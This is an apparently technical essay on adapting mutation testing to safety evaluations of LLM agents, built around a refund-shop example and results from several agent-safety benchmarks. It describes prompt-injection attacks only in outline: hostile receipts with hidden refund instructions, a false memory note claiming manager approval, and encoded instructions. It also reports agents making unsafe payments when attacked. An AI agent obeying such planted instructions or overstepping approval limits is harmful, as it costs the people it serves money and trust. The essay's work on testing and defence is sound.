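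A tester who uses templates knows exactly what changed. A language model may change the task while rewording it, so designs that use one need a filter. TAI3 checks that the meaning is unchanged, and SEFZ rejects requests that look like attacks. These filters are also language models, and their mistakes carry over into the test suite.

Models also repeat themselves when writing test cases. *SIRAJ* (Zhou, Elgohary and colleagues, 2025) reduced this repetition by showing the model the cases it had already written for the same harm. The 30 cases generated for each pairing of an agent with a risk category covered an average of 28.4 different sequences of tool calls, compared with 18.3 when the model could not see its earlier cases. GPT-5 identified these sequences from the test cases, so the figures measure the variety of the planned tool calls, not of the calls agents actually made.

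A test suite with model-written text can still be repeatable if the tester saves that text. Feng, Lin and colleagues (2026) do this in VERA, the system presented in *Safety Testing LLM Agents at Scale*. A model writes the calls that set up each starting environment, and VERA records them and replays them exactly in every run. The model also writes the checker, a program that examines the environment, the tool calls and the agent's replies.

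VERA begins with a harm and builds a task around it, the reverse of AgentS4D's approach. It compiled lists of 124 risks, 77 attack methods and 30 environments from about 800 papers. It combined these into 39,078 candidate goals and kept 1,600 as runnable scenarios, almost five times the 328 variants in AgentS4D. But if a model misinterprets a goal, the environment and the checker can both be wrong in the same way.

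### Fixed or adaptive risks

The simulated attacker in *AgentS4D* writes the risky text once and cannot watch the run. A real attacker might try again after a failure. SIRAJ imitates this by giving a model the record of a failed attempt and asking it to revise the test, up to three times. Each revision must keep the original harm, intent and sequence of tool calls.

Zhou and colleagues generated 1,920 seed cases for 16 agents and used 384 of them to measure the effect of revision. The table covers the cases that the agent refused at first and shows how many succeeded within three attempts.

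| What the revising model saw | GPT-5-mini | GPT-5 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from earlier attempts | 34.2% | 45.7% | 37.6% |
| The text of earlier attempts | 37.8% | 47.3% | 49.6% |
| The agent's recorded runs as well | 45.6% | 52.2% | 55.8% |

Adaptation therefore added between 6.5 and 18.2 points. Most successes did not depend on it, since three independent rewrites were enough in a third or more of the cases. A tester without an adaptive system would still learn a lot by writing several versions of each risk.

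VERA uses a control agent that talks to the agent under test for up to ten turns and adapts its approach according to what happens. Attacks through user messages alone succeeded 90.6 percent of the time, while agents completed 70.5 percent of the harmless versions. Feng, Lin and colleagues are mistaken to attribute the 20-point difference to adaptation, because one figure counts successful attacks and the other counts completed harmless tasks. They should have compared the adaptive attacks with the same attacks run from a fixed script.

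Adaptive tests also make agents harder to compare, because each agent faces a different test. In *EvoRiskBench*, Kuang and colleagues compromise by generating a case, running it three times, revising it based on the results, and then freezing the finished set. They tested nine combinations of model and harness on the same 450 cases, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813 with Codex had the highest rate of unsafe runs, at 68.4 percent. However, the feedback for revising the cases came from one fixed combination, so the finished set may be harder for that combination than for the others.

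For the shop, a fixed suite is better for checking whether this month's agent is safer than last month's. An adaptive test is more useful when the fixed suite turns up very few unsafe runs and the shop wants to know whether the agent is careful or the suite's risks are outdated.

### One change or several

*AgentS4D* plants one risk at one entry point in each test and excludes attacks that combine several entry points, so the tester has only one planted risk to examine when a run goes wrong. VERA has three versions of each scenario. The benign version contains only the legitimate task, the single-channel version adds hostile user messages, and the multi-channel version also changes some of the results that tools return.

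| Version and what it counts | Claude Code | Codex | OpenClaw | Hermes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign: task completed | 80.1% | 69.1% | 58.0% | 74.8% | 70.5% |
| Single-channel: attack succeeded | 95.2% | 91.1% | 82.8% | 93.4% | 90.6% |
| Multi-channel: attack succeeded | 93.1% | 95.8% | 89.1% | 97.8% | 93.9% |

The second channel raised the average attack success rate by only 3.3 points, and the rate for Claude Code fell by 2.1 points. Feng, Lin and colleagues conclude that user messages are the main weakness. They may be right, but attacks through user messages already succeeded so often that a second channel could add little.

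The design also lacks a version that combines an honest user with altered tool results, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of the altered results. The refund shop should worry about this case most, since its staff are honest and the hostile text comes from outside.

The benign version is still worth including because it shows whether the agent can do the task at all, and a failure on it may reveal a fault in the environment or the checker.

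Suppose the shop wants to study two risks: a hostile receipt, and a false note in the agent's memory that a manager has already approved the customer's refunds. It would need four versions of the task, one with neither risk, one with only the receipt, one with only the note, and one with both. If the agent makes an unsafe refund only when both are present, a suite that introduces only one risk at a time would miss the failure.

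## Finding variants that cannot test anything

Some variants produce a safe verdict for every agent, even a reckless one. If the $900 instruction is in a file that the refund agent has no reason to open, the run is safe and the suite's unsafe-run rate falls, but the shop learns nothing about how the agent treats such instructions. Mutation testers have a similar problem with equivalent mutants, which no test can kill, and their analysis of it helps find useless variants.

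### Why no procedure finds every equivalent mutant

The mutant `abs(amount) > 100` was easy to recognize as equivalent because the shop never issues negative refunds. Other cases are harder, and no procedure can decide for every pair of programs whether the two are equivalent. Budd and Angluin (1982) connected this problem to program testing in *Two notions of correctness and their relation to testing*.

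A small addition to the approval rule shows why. Suppose the harness runs another program, `audit()`, just before it:

```
audit()
needs_approval = amount > 100
```

The mutant again replaces `>` with `>=`. If `audit()` finishes, a refund of exactly $100 kills the mutant. If `audit()` runs forever, neither version reaches the second line, so no test can distinguish them. A procedure that recognized every equivalent mutant could therefore determine, for any program put in place of `audit()`, whether that program finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this for all programs.

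The proof rules out a method that is right about every mutant, but a method can still settle most of them and leave the rest to a person. This is worthwhile because equivalent mutants can be common: Shu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Multi-Lingual Equivalent Mutant Detection*, cite estimates of between 4 and 39 percent of all mutants. If a tester includes them in the total, even a suite that catches every other mutant will score below 100 percent.

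An agent's harness and tools are ordinary programs, so the same limit applies to them. The model may also behave differently from run to run, which makes equivalence harder even to define.

### Reaching the fault, changing the state and showing the change

A test kills a mutant only if it runs the altered code, the altered code puts the program into a different state, and the difference reaches something the test examines. Testers call these conditions reachability, infection and propagation. *Formal Analysis of Reachability, Infection and Propagation Conditions in Mutation Testing* (2024) derives them for a short program that decides whether a whole number is even. The program first makes any negative number positive, whereas the mutant sets any negative number to zero.

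| Input | Value in the original | Value in the mutant | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 7 | 7 | Both answer "odd", because the altered line never runs |
| −6 | 6 | 0 | Both answer "even", so the change does not show |
| −7 | 7 | 0 | The original answers "odd" and the mutant "even", so the test kills the mutant |

Only a negative odd number kills this mutant. The remaining possibility is that the altered line runs but changes nothing. In the approval rule, for example, `>` and `>=` give the same result for a $40 refund.

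A wrong result can also stay hidden. If the harness wrongly asks for approval of a $100 refund and the manager approves it within seconds, the refund ledger will look the same as usual. Foster and colleagues, whose system at Meta writes tests for small units of code, count a mutant as non-equivalent as soon as it changes the program's local state. But an agent safety test needs all three conditions, because a checker can check only what appears in the records.

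### Five ways a variant can fail

A variant is a test input, so the counterpart of an equivalent mutant is a variant on which no agent could be judged unsafe. The three conditions suggest five ways this can happen.

| Problem | Condition | Example in the shop | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| The task is broken | Reach | While adding the risk, the author deletes the kettle order from the database | Replace the risky text with harmless text and confirm that an agent can finish the job |
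| The agent never meets the risk | Reach | The $900 instruction is on page three of a receipt, and the email already contains everything the agent needs | Put a unique marker beside the instruction and search for it in the text the harness sent to the model |
| The content is not harmful | Change | The hidden instruction asks for a copy of the customer's own order to go to that customer | Have someone compare the requested act with the shop's rules |
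| The agent cannot do the harm | Change | The refund tool can pay only the card used for the purchase | Attempt the act with the agent's tools and permissions |
| The checker cannot see it | Show | The agent emails card details to a stranger, but the checker reads only the ledger | Give the checker a record that contains the harm |

The shop can do much of this with two short scripts for each variant. The first uses the agent's tools to do exactly what the risky text asks, and the safety checker should report that run as unsafe. The second does the job correctly, and the checker should pass it. Without the second script, the shop could miss the opposite defect, a variant that an agent fails whatever it does.

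A script can show that the tools permit a harm, but not that the model can plan it. Suppose an employee asks the agent to split a $900 refund into nine payments, and the agent loses count after three. To find out whether the agent was being careful or was just incompetent, the shop can repeat the request in a setting where a manager has approved it. If the agent still loses count, its failure to make the forbidden payments is not evidence of restraint.

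*Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) compares models' general ability, measured by two tests of knowledge and reasoning, with their behavior as agents. More able models tended to succeed at more tasks (a correlation of +0.60 across 20 models) but to score lower on safety in tests of whether agents act against the people they work for (−0.44 across 21 models). Weaker models may have looked safer partly because they could not carry out a harmful plan, though a correlation across so few models cannot establish this.

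Sometimes the agent cannot do the harm because a safeguard works. If the harness blocks unapproved refunds above $100, no variant can produce one. The shop can still learn from counting attempts, since a model that attempts such a refund would succeed if the block failed. It should report attempts separately from completed refunds.

### Safe runs that never met the risk

*AgentS4D* recorded contact for each entry point. For an uploaded file, it required a record that the agent had opened, read, searched or converted the file. For a web page, it required the request and the response. Installing a skill did not count as contact; something in the skill had to reach the agent.

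They report three rates that together reveal how many runs lacked this evidence. Let T be all 6,560 runs, U the unsafe runs and I the inconclusive ones. Let H be the safe runs with either confirmed contact or an explicit defense, meaning evidence that the agent recognized the risk and acted to avoid it. N is the remaining safe runs. The reported rates are then

U / T = 68.00%

U / (U + H) = 75.75%

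H / (T − I) = 22.20%

The missing counts follow in four steps:

1. U is 0.6800 × 6,560, or about 4,461.
2. U + H is 4,461 / 0.7575, or about 5,889, so H is about 1,428.
3. T − I is 1,428 / 0.2220, or about 6,432, so I is about 128.
4. N is 6,432 − 5,889, or about 543.

The appendix to *AgentS4D* also reports 543 safe runs without confirmed contact or an explicit defense, and 128 inconclusive runs. In 489 of the 543, the agent bypassed the item that carried the risk, and in the other 54, the contact status was unavailable. Of the inconclusive runs, 97 had failed to export the agent's files.

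Only 21.8 percent of all runs were safe with contact or an explicit defense, compared with the 32 percent safe rate implied by subtracting the 68 percent unsafe rate from 100. Only 356 runs, or 5.4 percent, included an explicit defense. That figure may be too low, because a language model looked for these defenses in excerpts totaling at most 4,000 characters per run and was instructed to treat ambiguous evidence as no defense.

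In the remaining 1,072 safe runs with contact, the agent encountered the risk and triggered no unsafe signal, but the classifier found no explicit defense. *AgentCanary* (2026), a benchmark that scores safe outcomes and awareness of an attack separately, has a similar group of results, mostly from tests that hide instructions in outside material. Its developers predict that small changes to the attack could make these outcomes unsafe. This is plausible, but an agent may also ignore an irrelevant instruction without commenting on it, as a good refund agent often should.

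The same arithmetic, applied to the rates for each entry point, shows where contact was missing.

| Entry point | Safe runs | Safe runs without confirmed contact or explicit defense | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current user message | 262 | 15 | 6% |
| Uploaded file | 637 | 81 | 13% |
| Web page | 489 | 248 | 51% |
| External skill | 242 | 119 | 49% |
| Long-term memory | 78 | 20 | 26% |
| Tool service | 263 | 60 | 23% |

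About half of the safe runs with web pages and skills are therefore poor evidence that the agent can handle a hostile page or skill. An agent can often finish an office task without following a link, but it can hardly avoid reading the user's message.

Missing contact can also distort comparisons between agents. Claude Code with Qwen3.7-Plus was unsafe in 46.3 percent of all runs, and OpenClaw with MiniMax-M3 in 58.2 percent. After the developers excluded inconclusive runs and safe runs without contact or defense, the rates were 60.8 and 61.4 percent, so most of the first agent's apparent advantage came from runs that showed little about how it would handle the risk.

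Which rate to use depends on the question. If the refund agent avoids hostile pages because it opens only what it needs, its customers benefit, and the rate over all runs reflects that. The rate after contact is a better guide to what will happen when the agent does need a hostile page. But because each agent meets different risks, comparing agents by this rate means comparing them on different sets of variants.

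The evidence of contact also has limits. In variant 064, which contains the false human-resources memo and the table of invented personal data, accessing either file counts as contact. An agent that opened only the table would count as having met the risk without seeing the memo's instruction. The developers also included every unsafe run when calculating the 75.75 percent figure, without checking for contact, so an agent that listed system folders on its own initiative could count as having fallen for an instruction it never read.

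If one agent behaves safely but never opens the file containing the instruction, that alone is no reason for the refund shop to discard the variant, since another agent might open the file. If several agents are tried and none opens it, the shop should move the instruction somewhere they are likely to look, provided a real attacker could put it there too.

### Filtering variants with a baseline agent

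*SAFESEARCH* (Dong, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tests agents that answer questions by searching the web, and discards weak cases before the main experiment. Each case has a harmless question, one unreliable web page that the tester adds to the genuine search results, and a checklist describing the harmful answer.

For every proposed case, they ran a baseline agent built on Qwen3-8B, a small open model, with and without the unreliable page. They kept the case only if the agent gave the harmful answer with the page (attainability) and did not give it without the page (integrity). Meeting the attainability criterion means that, in a single run, the agent did the harm and the checker detected it. The integrity criterion removes questions that would have produced the harmful answer anyway.

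Dong and colleagues filtered 2,590 cases to obtain 60 for each of five risks, keeping 11.6 percent overall. They kept 31.3 percent of the advertising cases but only 6.8 percent of the prompt injections. The integrity criterion worked well on other agents, which gave harmful answers in an average of 0.81 percent of runs without the unreliable page. With the page, the worst agent gave harmful answers in 90.5 percent of runs.

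Such a filter could select for the weaknesses of one old agent. Qwen3-8B came out in 2025 and has only 8 billion parameters, so the cases it fails might be trivial for a better model. To check this, Dong and colleagues generated 300 advertising cases and filtered them with both Qwen3-8B and GPT-5-mini set to minimal reasoning. GPT-5-mini failed 27 cases, and Qwen3-8B failed another 108 that GPT-5-mini passed. The table shows how often five of the nine models they then tested gave the harmful answer.

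| Model tested | Cases that fooled GPT-5-mini | Cases that fooled Qwen3-8B but not GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 77.8% | 66.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 85.2% | 81.2% |
| Kimi-K2 | 84.0% | 56.5% |
| o4-mini | 86.4% | 49.7% |
| GPT-5-mini, medium reasoning | 30.9% | 6.2% |

The objection is partly right. GPT-5-mini had resisted four fifths of the cases that survived either filter, and with more reasoning it seldom failed them. A team with a strong agent would waste most of its runs on such cases. But they also fooled models other than Qwen3-8B, including o4-mini about half the time and GPT-4.1-mini more often.

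A stronger baseline also produced harder cases for all nine models. Some of the increase for GPT-5-mini was inevitable, because a version of the same model had selected the cases. Kimi-K2 and o4-mini were not used to select cases, but their rates still rose by 27.5 and 36.7 points. All these models are now old, so a tester should choose a newer baseline and replace it regularly.

The experiment provides no evidence about the 165 cases that neither baseline failed. In some, the harm may have been impossible, while others may have worked only on an agent with a different weakness. The filter discards both kinds. Scripted runs avoid this because they show whether the harm is possible without requiring a particular model to fall for the attack. The shop could then use several baseline agents to estimate difficulty, and keep a few cases that none of them failed.

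One run per version is also weak evidence for a decision. Qwen3-8B had given the harmful answer once in every case that passed the filter, but when Dong and colleagues ran it again with some randomness in its output, it gave the harmful answer 85.5 percent of the time. Because the filter keeps attacks that have already worked, the resulting rates cannot be used to estimate how often harmful answers occur in ordinary use.

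### Duplicates and subsumption

A variant that works can still add nothing to the suite if it duplicates another. Gopinath and colleagues point out that an input that kills N duplicate mutants has in effect killed one, but the mutation score counts N. If the duplicates survive, they exaggerate how much remains to be tested.

Exact copies are easy to remove. *Boosting LLMs for Mutation Generation* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) defines a duplicate as a mutant whose text is identical to the original program or to another mutant. Two earlier methods that use language models produced about 86 and 87 percent non-duplicate mutants. The paper's method, which shows the model relevant examples of real bugs and trains it on realistic mutants, raised this to 95.6 percent.

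Redundancy is harder to spot when the mutants differ. For non-equivalent mutants, *Dynamic Mutant Subsumption Analysis using LittleDarwin* (2018) defines mutant A as subsuming mutant B if every input that kills A also kills B.

| Mutant of `amount > 100` | Refunds that kill it |
|---|---|
| `amount >= 100` | Exactly $100 |
| `amount > 200` | Above $100 and up to $200 |
| `amount > 1000` | Above $100 and up to $1,000 |
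| `amount < 100` | Any amount except $100 |

Any refund that kills `amount > 200` also kills `amount > 1000` and `amount < 100`, so those two mutants are subsumed. Killing `amount > 200` and `amount >= 100` is therefore enough to kill all four. The shop's original tests, at $40 and $250, scored 50 percent, but they killed only the two subsumed mutants and neither of the two that matter.

Subsumed mutants are very common. *Assessing and Improving the Mutation Testing Practice of PIT* (2016) cites studies in which only 9 or 10 percent of Java mutants from one tool, and 1 percent of C mutants from another, contributed to the score. According to *Freeing Testers from Polluting Test Objectives* (2017), methods for testing with a smaller selection of mutants seemed to perform well, but did poorly once researchers removed the redundant mutants from the score.

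No general procedure can identify every case of subsumption. *Cerebro* (2021) explains that this would require knowing how a mutant behaves on every possible input. Testers instead infer subsumption from the results of the tests they have, so a relation found this way may disappear when someone adds another test.

The same idea applies to the faults planted in the refund agent. If the agent always follows its written rules, any refund that exposes an approval limit mistyped as $1,000 also exposes a deleted approval rule. But a $1,500 refund exposes only the deleted rule. Killing both mutants is therefore weaker evidence for the suite than killing two unrelated ones.

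Because variants are tests, the rule for removing redundancy is reversed, and the shop should keep the variant that catches more agents. Suppose every agent that obeys an encoded copy of a hostile instruction also obeys the plain version. The encoded copy then detects no additional unsafe agents. But the next agent might recognize the plain version as an attack and still decode and obey the encoded copy, so the shop should archive that copy rather than delete it.

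### Meta's approach and automatic detection

Engineers using ACH, Meta's system for generating privacy tests, don't have to look for equivalent mutants. A language model writes both the mutants and the tests, and engineers see only tests that have already killed a mutant. Any mutant they choose to look at is therefore not equivalent.

Equivalent mutants still waste computing time, so ACH uses the model to check whether the two versions of the code always do the same thing. Foster and colleagues checked 381 mutants by hand and found that 137, or 36 percent, were equivalent. If an "unsure" answer counts as a rejection, the detector had a precision of 0.79, meaning that 79 percent of the mutants it rejected were equivalent. Its recall was 0.47, so it found just under half of the equivalent ones. The researchers cared more about precision, because rejecting a useful mutant could lose a useful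 test, while keeping an equivalent one only wastes computing time.

These figures rose to 0.95 and 0.96 after simple preprocessing that removed mutants identical to the original and stripped comments the model had added. In 93 of the 381 mutants, the model had only inserted a comment. Some of these comments announced a bug that the code did not contain, which could mislead the detector. Most of the mutants were obviously equivalent or obviously different, and the person checking them had to think noticeably longer about only 10, so Foster and colleagues do not credit the improvement to any deep understanding of programs.

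Wang and colleagues, by contrast, treat equivalent mutants as rare enough to ignore when calculating a score. That would have been a mistake at Meta, where 44 of 288 mutants (15 percent) were equivalent, even after excluding another 93 that only added comments.

When the refund shop wants new tests, it can copy ACH by showing its staff only variants on which some agent or script has done harm. It cannot calculate an unsafe-run rate this way, because the rate would be 100 percent by construction if it discarded every variant that its agent handled safely. ACH can ignore surviving mutants because it is meant to produce tests, not to measure how good the existing ones are.

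Shu and colleagues tested automatic detection more broadly, on 3,302 pairs of original and mutated Java code and 1,088 pairs in C. They used half the pairs for training and half for testing. The table gives the best F1 score for each type of method. F1 combines precision and recall, and they averaged it over equivalent and non-equivalent mutants.

| Method | Java | C |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing the compiled programs | 50.8% | 10.1% |
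| Conventional machine learning | 72.2% | 69.1% |
| Prompting a language model | 60.5% | 59.5% |
| Fine-tuning a language model for the task | 86.6% | 91.6% |

Fine-tuning was clearly the best method in this experiment. Shu and colleagues divided the mutants at random, so the training and test sets almost certainly contained mutants of the same programs, and the scores may be lower on unfamiliar software. The compiler method did badly partly because the researchers counted code that failed to compile as an error.

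The prompting results are out of date, even though the study appeared in 2026, because the prompted models included GPT-3.5-Turbo and the June 2023 version of GPT-4. Their low scores are weak evidence about current models. A current model could reasonably be used to look for suspicious variants in the refund suite, such as a hidden instruction to do something harmless. The shop should still try the scripted runs before discarding a variant, because whether it can test anything also depends on the tools, the permissions and the checker.

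## Judging detection when an agent behaves differently on each run

The earlier table of kills for the refund agent assumed that each version does the same thing every time it runs a test, but real agents vary between runs. The refund agent may word its reply differently, look up the order twice, or occasionally pay without asking. If any change in output counted as a kill, the first test would kill almost every mutant, and it would also kill a copy with no fault.

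Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured this variation in coding agents. They combined three models with two harnesses and two randomness settings, and ran each combination ten times on 500 programming tasks, for 60,000 runs in all. The share of tasks solved differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between a combination's best and worst rounds. Setting the model's randomness to zero did not remove the variation. In one pair of runs at that setting, the text matched for 93 tokens (pieces of words) before one run continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". One then searched a single file and the other a whole folder, and only the wider search led to a working fix.

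An agent's average score can be stable across runs even when its results on individual tests are not. In *AgentLens* (2026), one agent attempted 32 test scenarios five times each. Its overall score had a standard deviation of only 0.94 on a 100-point scale, but it passed 15 scenarios every time, failed one every time, and had mixed results on the other 16. A single test is enough to kill a mutant, so judging detection requires looking at the variation in individual tests rather than in the average.

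Ordinary software has a milder version of the problem. *FlakiMe* (2019) describes how a flaky test, one that passes or fails unpredictably, can pass on the original program and fail on a mutant by chance, without detecting it. *Mutation Testing with Hyperproperties* (2019) distinguishes tests that potentially kill a mutant from tests that definitely kill it, however the random choices turn out. Under its definition, a mutant is equivalent to the original if it does only things the original could also do. That definition is too strict for agents, for which a kill has to be a difference in rates. If deleting a warning raises the refund agent's unsafe-run rate from 2 to 40 percent, the shop would want to know, even though the original could also have made every one of those payments.

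### Pass, fail or inconclusive

Bhardwaj starts with the verdict on a single test. The tester runs the agent n times, finds the share of runs that pass, p̂, and calculates a range of plausible values for the true pass rate. The range is the Wilson interval:

[p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

For 95 percent confidence, z is 1.96. The test passes if the whole interval is at or above a chosen threshold and fails if the whole interval is below it. Otherwise the verdict is inconclusive.

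Suppose the threshold is 85 percent and the agent passes 90 percent of its runs.

| Runs | Passes | 95% interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 45 | 78.6% to 95.7% | Inconclusive |
| 100 | 90 | 82.6% to 94.5% | Inconclusive |
| 200 | 180 | 85.1% to 93.4% | Pass |

The result at 200 runs is only just a pass. With 179 passes instead of 180, the lower end of the interval falls to 84.5 percent and the verdict is inconclusive again. A threshold of 85 percent would also be far too low for unsafe payments, and higher thresholds need more runs.

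### Three ways to kill a mutant

Bhardwaj counts a mutant as killed if at least one of three things happens on at least one test:

1. The verdict on the mutant differs from the verdict on the original.
2. The pass rates differ by at least a chosen minimum, and the difference is statistically significant.
3. The distribution of outputs, or of some feature of the runs such as their length, differs significantly.

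The verdict condition is unreliable if taken literally, even though it looks the most demanding. If an agent with a true pass rate of 90 percent is judged twice against the 85 percent threshold, on 200 runs each time, it will pass about 56 percent of the time and otherwise be inconclusive. The two verdicts will therefore differ about half the time, even though nothing has changed. Bhardwaj's commentary describes this condition as a flip between pass and fail, and a tester should count only those flips.

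The distribution condition has a different weakness, which is that it would kill a mutant that writes longer emails but handles money as before. This helps detect that an agent has changed, but a safety suite could earn a high score by detecting changes in style. Bhardwaj tried a related method that compares a summary of each run's tool use, length and cost, and reports that it detected behavioral changes with a power of 86 percent, while pass rates detected none. But the experiments contained no planted regressions, so we can't tell how many of those detections were false alarms. A significant difference in the unsafe-run rate is the better default for a safety suite.

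### Mutants presumed equivalent

An agent mutant is equivalent if, for every input, its outputs have exactly the same distribution as the original agent's. No tester can check this, so Bhardwaj presumes a mutant is equivalent, and leaves it out of the mutation score, if a fixed number of runs on each of a fixed number of tests reveals no statistically significant difference.

This rule can give a bad suite a high score. The shop's suite of ten hostile emails killed only one of four agent mutants. If the shop used those ten tests to look for equivalent mutants, it would presume the other three equivalent, including the one with no approval rule, and the suite's score would rise from 1/4 to 1/1. Running fewer repetitions would have a similar effect, because real differences would rarely be statistically significant.

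The shop should use tests from outside the suite it is scoring to check whether a mutant is equivalent to the original. Kahani and Bagherzadeh do something like this. They use a full reference set of tests to decide which mutants are killable, then use the same denominator for every suite. It also helps to ask for positive evidence of equivalence, such as a confidence interval showing that the two unsafe-run rates differ by less than one percentage point, because finding no difference may only mean that the shop ran too few tests.

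### How often a harmless mutant dies

A simpler rule is to take a majority. Kahani and Bagherzadeh run the original agent three times on each test and record its majority behavior. A test kills a mutant if at least two of the mutant's three runs differ from that behavior.

Suppose an unchanged agent departs from its usual behavior in 10 percent of runs. The chance of at least two departures in three runs is

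3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

That is 2.8 percent, which sounds fine for one test. But a suite of 50 independent tests has 50 chances to get it wrong:

1 − (1 − 0.028)⁵⁰ ≈ 0.76

So a suite of 50 tests would kill a fault-free mutant about 76 percent of the time. More repetitions help, but slowly.

| Runs per test | One test misfires | At least one of 50 misfires | Runs per mutant |
|---|---|---|---|
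| 1 | 10% | 99.5% | 50 |
| 3 | 2.8% | 76% | 150 |
| 5 | 0.86% | 35% | 250 |
| 7 | 0.27% | 13% | 350 |
| 9 | 0.09% | 4.4% | 450 |

False kills can inflate a mutation score. Suppose this suite, with three runs per test, can detect 10 of 30 mutants. It will also kill about 15 of the other 20 by chance, so its score will be about 84 percent instead of 33. The shop could raise the score further by adding tests unrelated to the faults.

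The 10 percent figure is only an illustration. If an agent departs from its usual behavior in 30 percent of runs, a majority vote over three runs misfires 22 percent of the time. If it splits evenly between two behaviors, it has no usual behavior, and more runs won't make a majority vote reliable. On the other hand, tests built from the same seed task may misfire together, which lowers the chance that at least one will.

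Kahani and Bagherzadeh limit false kills by running each mutant only on tests connected to the part they changed. They acknowledge that some false kills remain but give no rate. They also reuse the same three recorded runs of the original for every mutant, so if those runs happened to be unusual, the same test could falsely kill many mutants.

Tambon, Khomh and Antoniol (2022), in *A Probabilistic Framework for Mutation Testing in Deep Neural Networks*, measured false kills, in which unmutated networks are mistaken for mutants. They studied networks that recognize handwritten digits. The randomness in these networks comes from training, so they trained 200 copies of the same unmutated network and split them into two groups. They then repeatedly drew 20 copies from each group and applied an existing statistical test, which counted a difference as a kill only if it was both statistically significant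 and sizable. False kills occurred in 6 percent of comparisons. For real mutants, which were trained on less data, the result often depended on which copies were drawn. Removing 9 percent of the training data led to a kill in 45 percent of comparisons, and removing 31 percent led to a kill every time.

Tambon and colleagues conclude that testers should estimate how likely a kill is rather than give a yes or no. *Quality-Driven Selective Mutation for Deep Learning* (2026) uses a similar measure, the share of retrained copies that a given input kills. The shop can use the same measure. For the control, it should put several unmodified copies of the refund agent through the whole procedure as if they were mutants. If the suite kills half of these copies, its mutation score means very little.

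### What correction and repetition cost

When there are many chances of error, the standard remedy is to require stronger evidence from each test. For verdicts on a whole suite, Bhardwaj uses the Holm–Bonferroni correction, which sorts the tests by p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if nothing had changed. With 50 tests and a 5 percent limit on false alarms, the smallest p-value must be at most 0.05/50, or 0.001, the next at most 0.05/49, and so on. Since one test is enough for a kill, a tester who wants to limit false kills needs at least one p-value of 0.001 or less.

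Stronger evidence takes more runs. The table applies Bhardwaj's sample-size formula for comparing two versions, with a 90 percent chance of detecting the fault.

| Pass rate, original and mutant | Runs of each version, uncorrected | Runs of each version, corrected for 50 tests |
|---|---|---|
| 90% and 80% | 215 | 478 |
| 90% and 40% | 12 | 26 |

A fault that makes the agent misbehave in most runs takes few runs to detect, even after correction. Detecting a fault that shows up in an extra tenth of runs would take almost 24,000 runs of each mutant across 50 tests. The tester needs only one set of runs of the original, because every mutant can be compared with that same set.

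Detecting a change in the average score over many tasks takes fewer runs of each task. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, with typical variation, nine full rounds of each agent give an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of two percentage points in the average. A one-point difference takes 36 rounds, and a ten-point difference takes one. But each round consisted of 500 tasks, and a change in the average does not show which test caught the fault.

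Sequential testing saves runs by stopping as soon as the evidence is clear. Bhardwaj adapts a method that Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. Suppose a tester wants to know whether an agent still passes 90 percent of runs or has dropped to 80. The tester keeps a running total, subtracting 0.118 for every passed run and adding 0.693 for every failed one. The size of each number reflects how much more likely that result is at one pass rate than at the other. The agent passes the test if the total falls to −2.25 and fails if it reaches 2.89. An agent that passes its first 20 runs therefore passes the test, and each failed run cancels about six passed ones.

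Bhardwaj says the sequential test needs an average of 52 runs if the agent is fine and 34 if it has got worse, compared with 109 for a test of fixed length. The paper's formulas give about 54 in both cases, so a saving of about half is more realistic. In the paper's experiments, the sequential test stopped after 22 runs instead of 100, but every agent had a pass rate of 100 percent, which is close to the quickest case possible. The test's error limits hold only if the tester fixes the stopping rule in advance, not if they keep adding runs until the verdict looks good.

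The shop could save more by running each mutant three times on all 50 tests, then repeating only the tests that seemed to kill it, with three new runs each. With random departures in 10 percent of runs, a harmless mutant would be falsely killed only if the same test gave the wrong result in both rounds, and the chance of that across the suite drops from 76 to about 4 percent. The second round adds about four runs on average for a harmless mutant, while running every test nine times would add 300. The drawback is that a given test would confirm a fault that shows up in only half the runs just a quarter of the time.

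The cost of running tests repeatedly depends on the agent. Bhardwaj estimates $5 to $15 for a complex run on a leading model, so 50 tests with 100 runs each would cost $25,000 to $75,000. The 7,605 runs in the paper's experiments were short and cost $227 in total, or about three cents each.

### Harms too rare to see

An agent can behave safely in every run of a test and still have a true unsafe-run rate above zero. If that rate is p, the chance of n safe runs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the highest rate consistent with n safe runs at 95 percent confidence, which is close to 3/n for large n.

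| Runs with no failure | Upper 95% bound on the unsafe-run rate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 |

Suppose the refund agent handles 1,000 emails a day and sends money to a stranger in one of every 10,000 emails. The shop would lose money about every ten days, but a test of 100 runs would have a 99 percent chance of finding nothing. To rule out a rate above 1 in 10,000, the shop needs about 30,000 runs without a failure. If one run fails, it needs about 47,000 in total. The 30,000 runs would cost about $900 at three cents each, or $150,000 to $450,000 at $5 to $15 each.

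Even then, the bound applies only to the mix of situations the shop tested. Thirty thousand runs with one hostile email are weak evidence about a differently worded one, and an attacker can look for the wording that works best. For harms this rare, it makes more sense to block the payment in the harness and test the blocking code directly.

### Three runs of the same case

Ma, Du and colleagues (2026) show in *ASEval* how much the result depends on the way a tester combines repeated runs. They generated multi-turn tests for OpenClaw agents with 11 models and ran every risky case three times. The table covers the 726 cases that exploit features specific to agents, such as saved memory.

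| Target risk occurred in | Average of 11 agents | GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5-35B |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one run | 47.4% | 15.2% | 77.7% |
| At least two runs | 34.1% | 5.7% | 62.8% |
| All three runs | 21.8% | 2.1% | 43.7% |

The average of the three rows in a column is the share of runs that were unsafe, which is 34.4 percent for the 11 agents together. If every case had that chance of failure with every agent, about 72 percent would have failed at least once and 4 percent all three times. The actual figures are much closer together, so some combinations of case and agent fail almost every time and others almost never. About a quarter of the cases failed in some runs but not in others.

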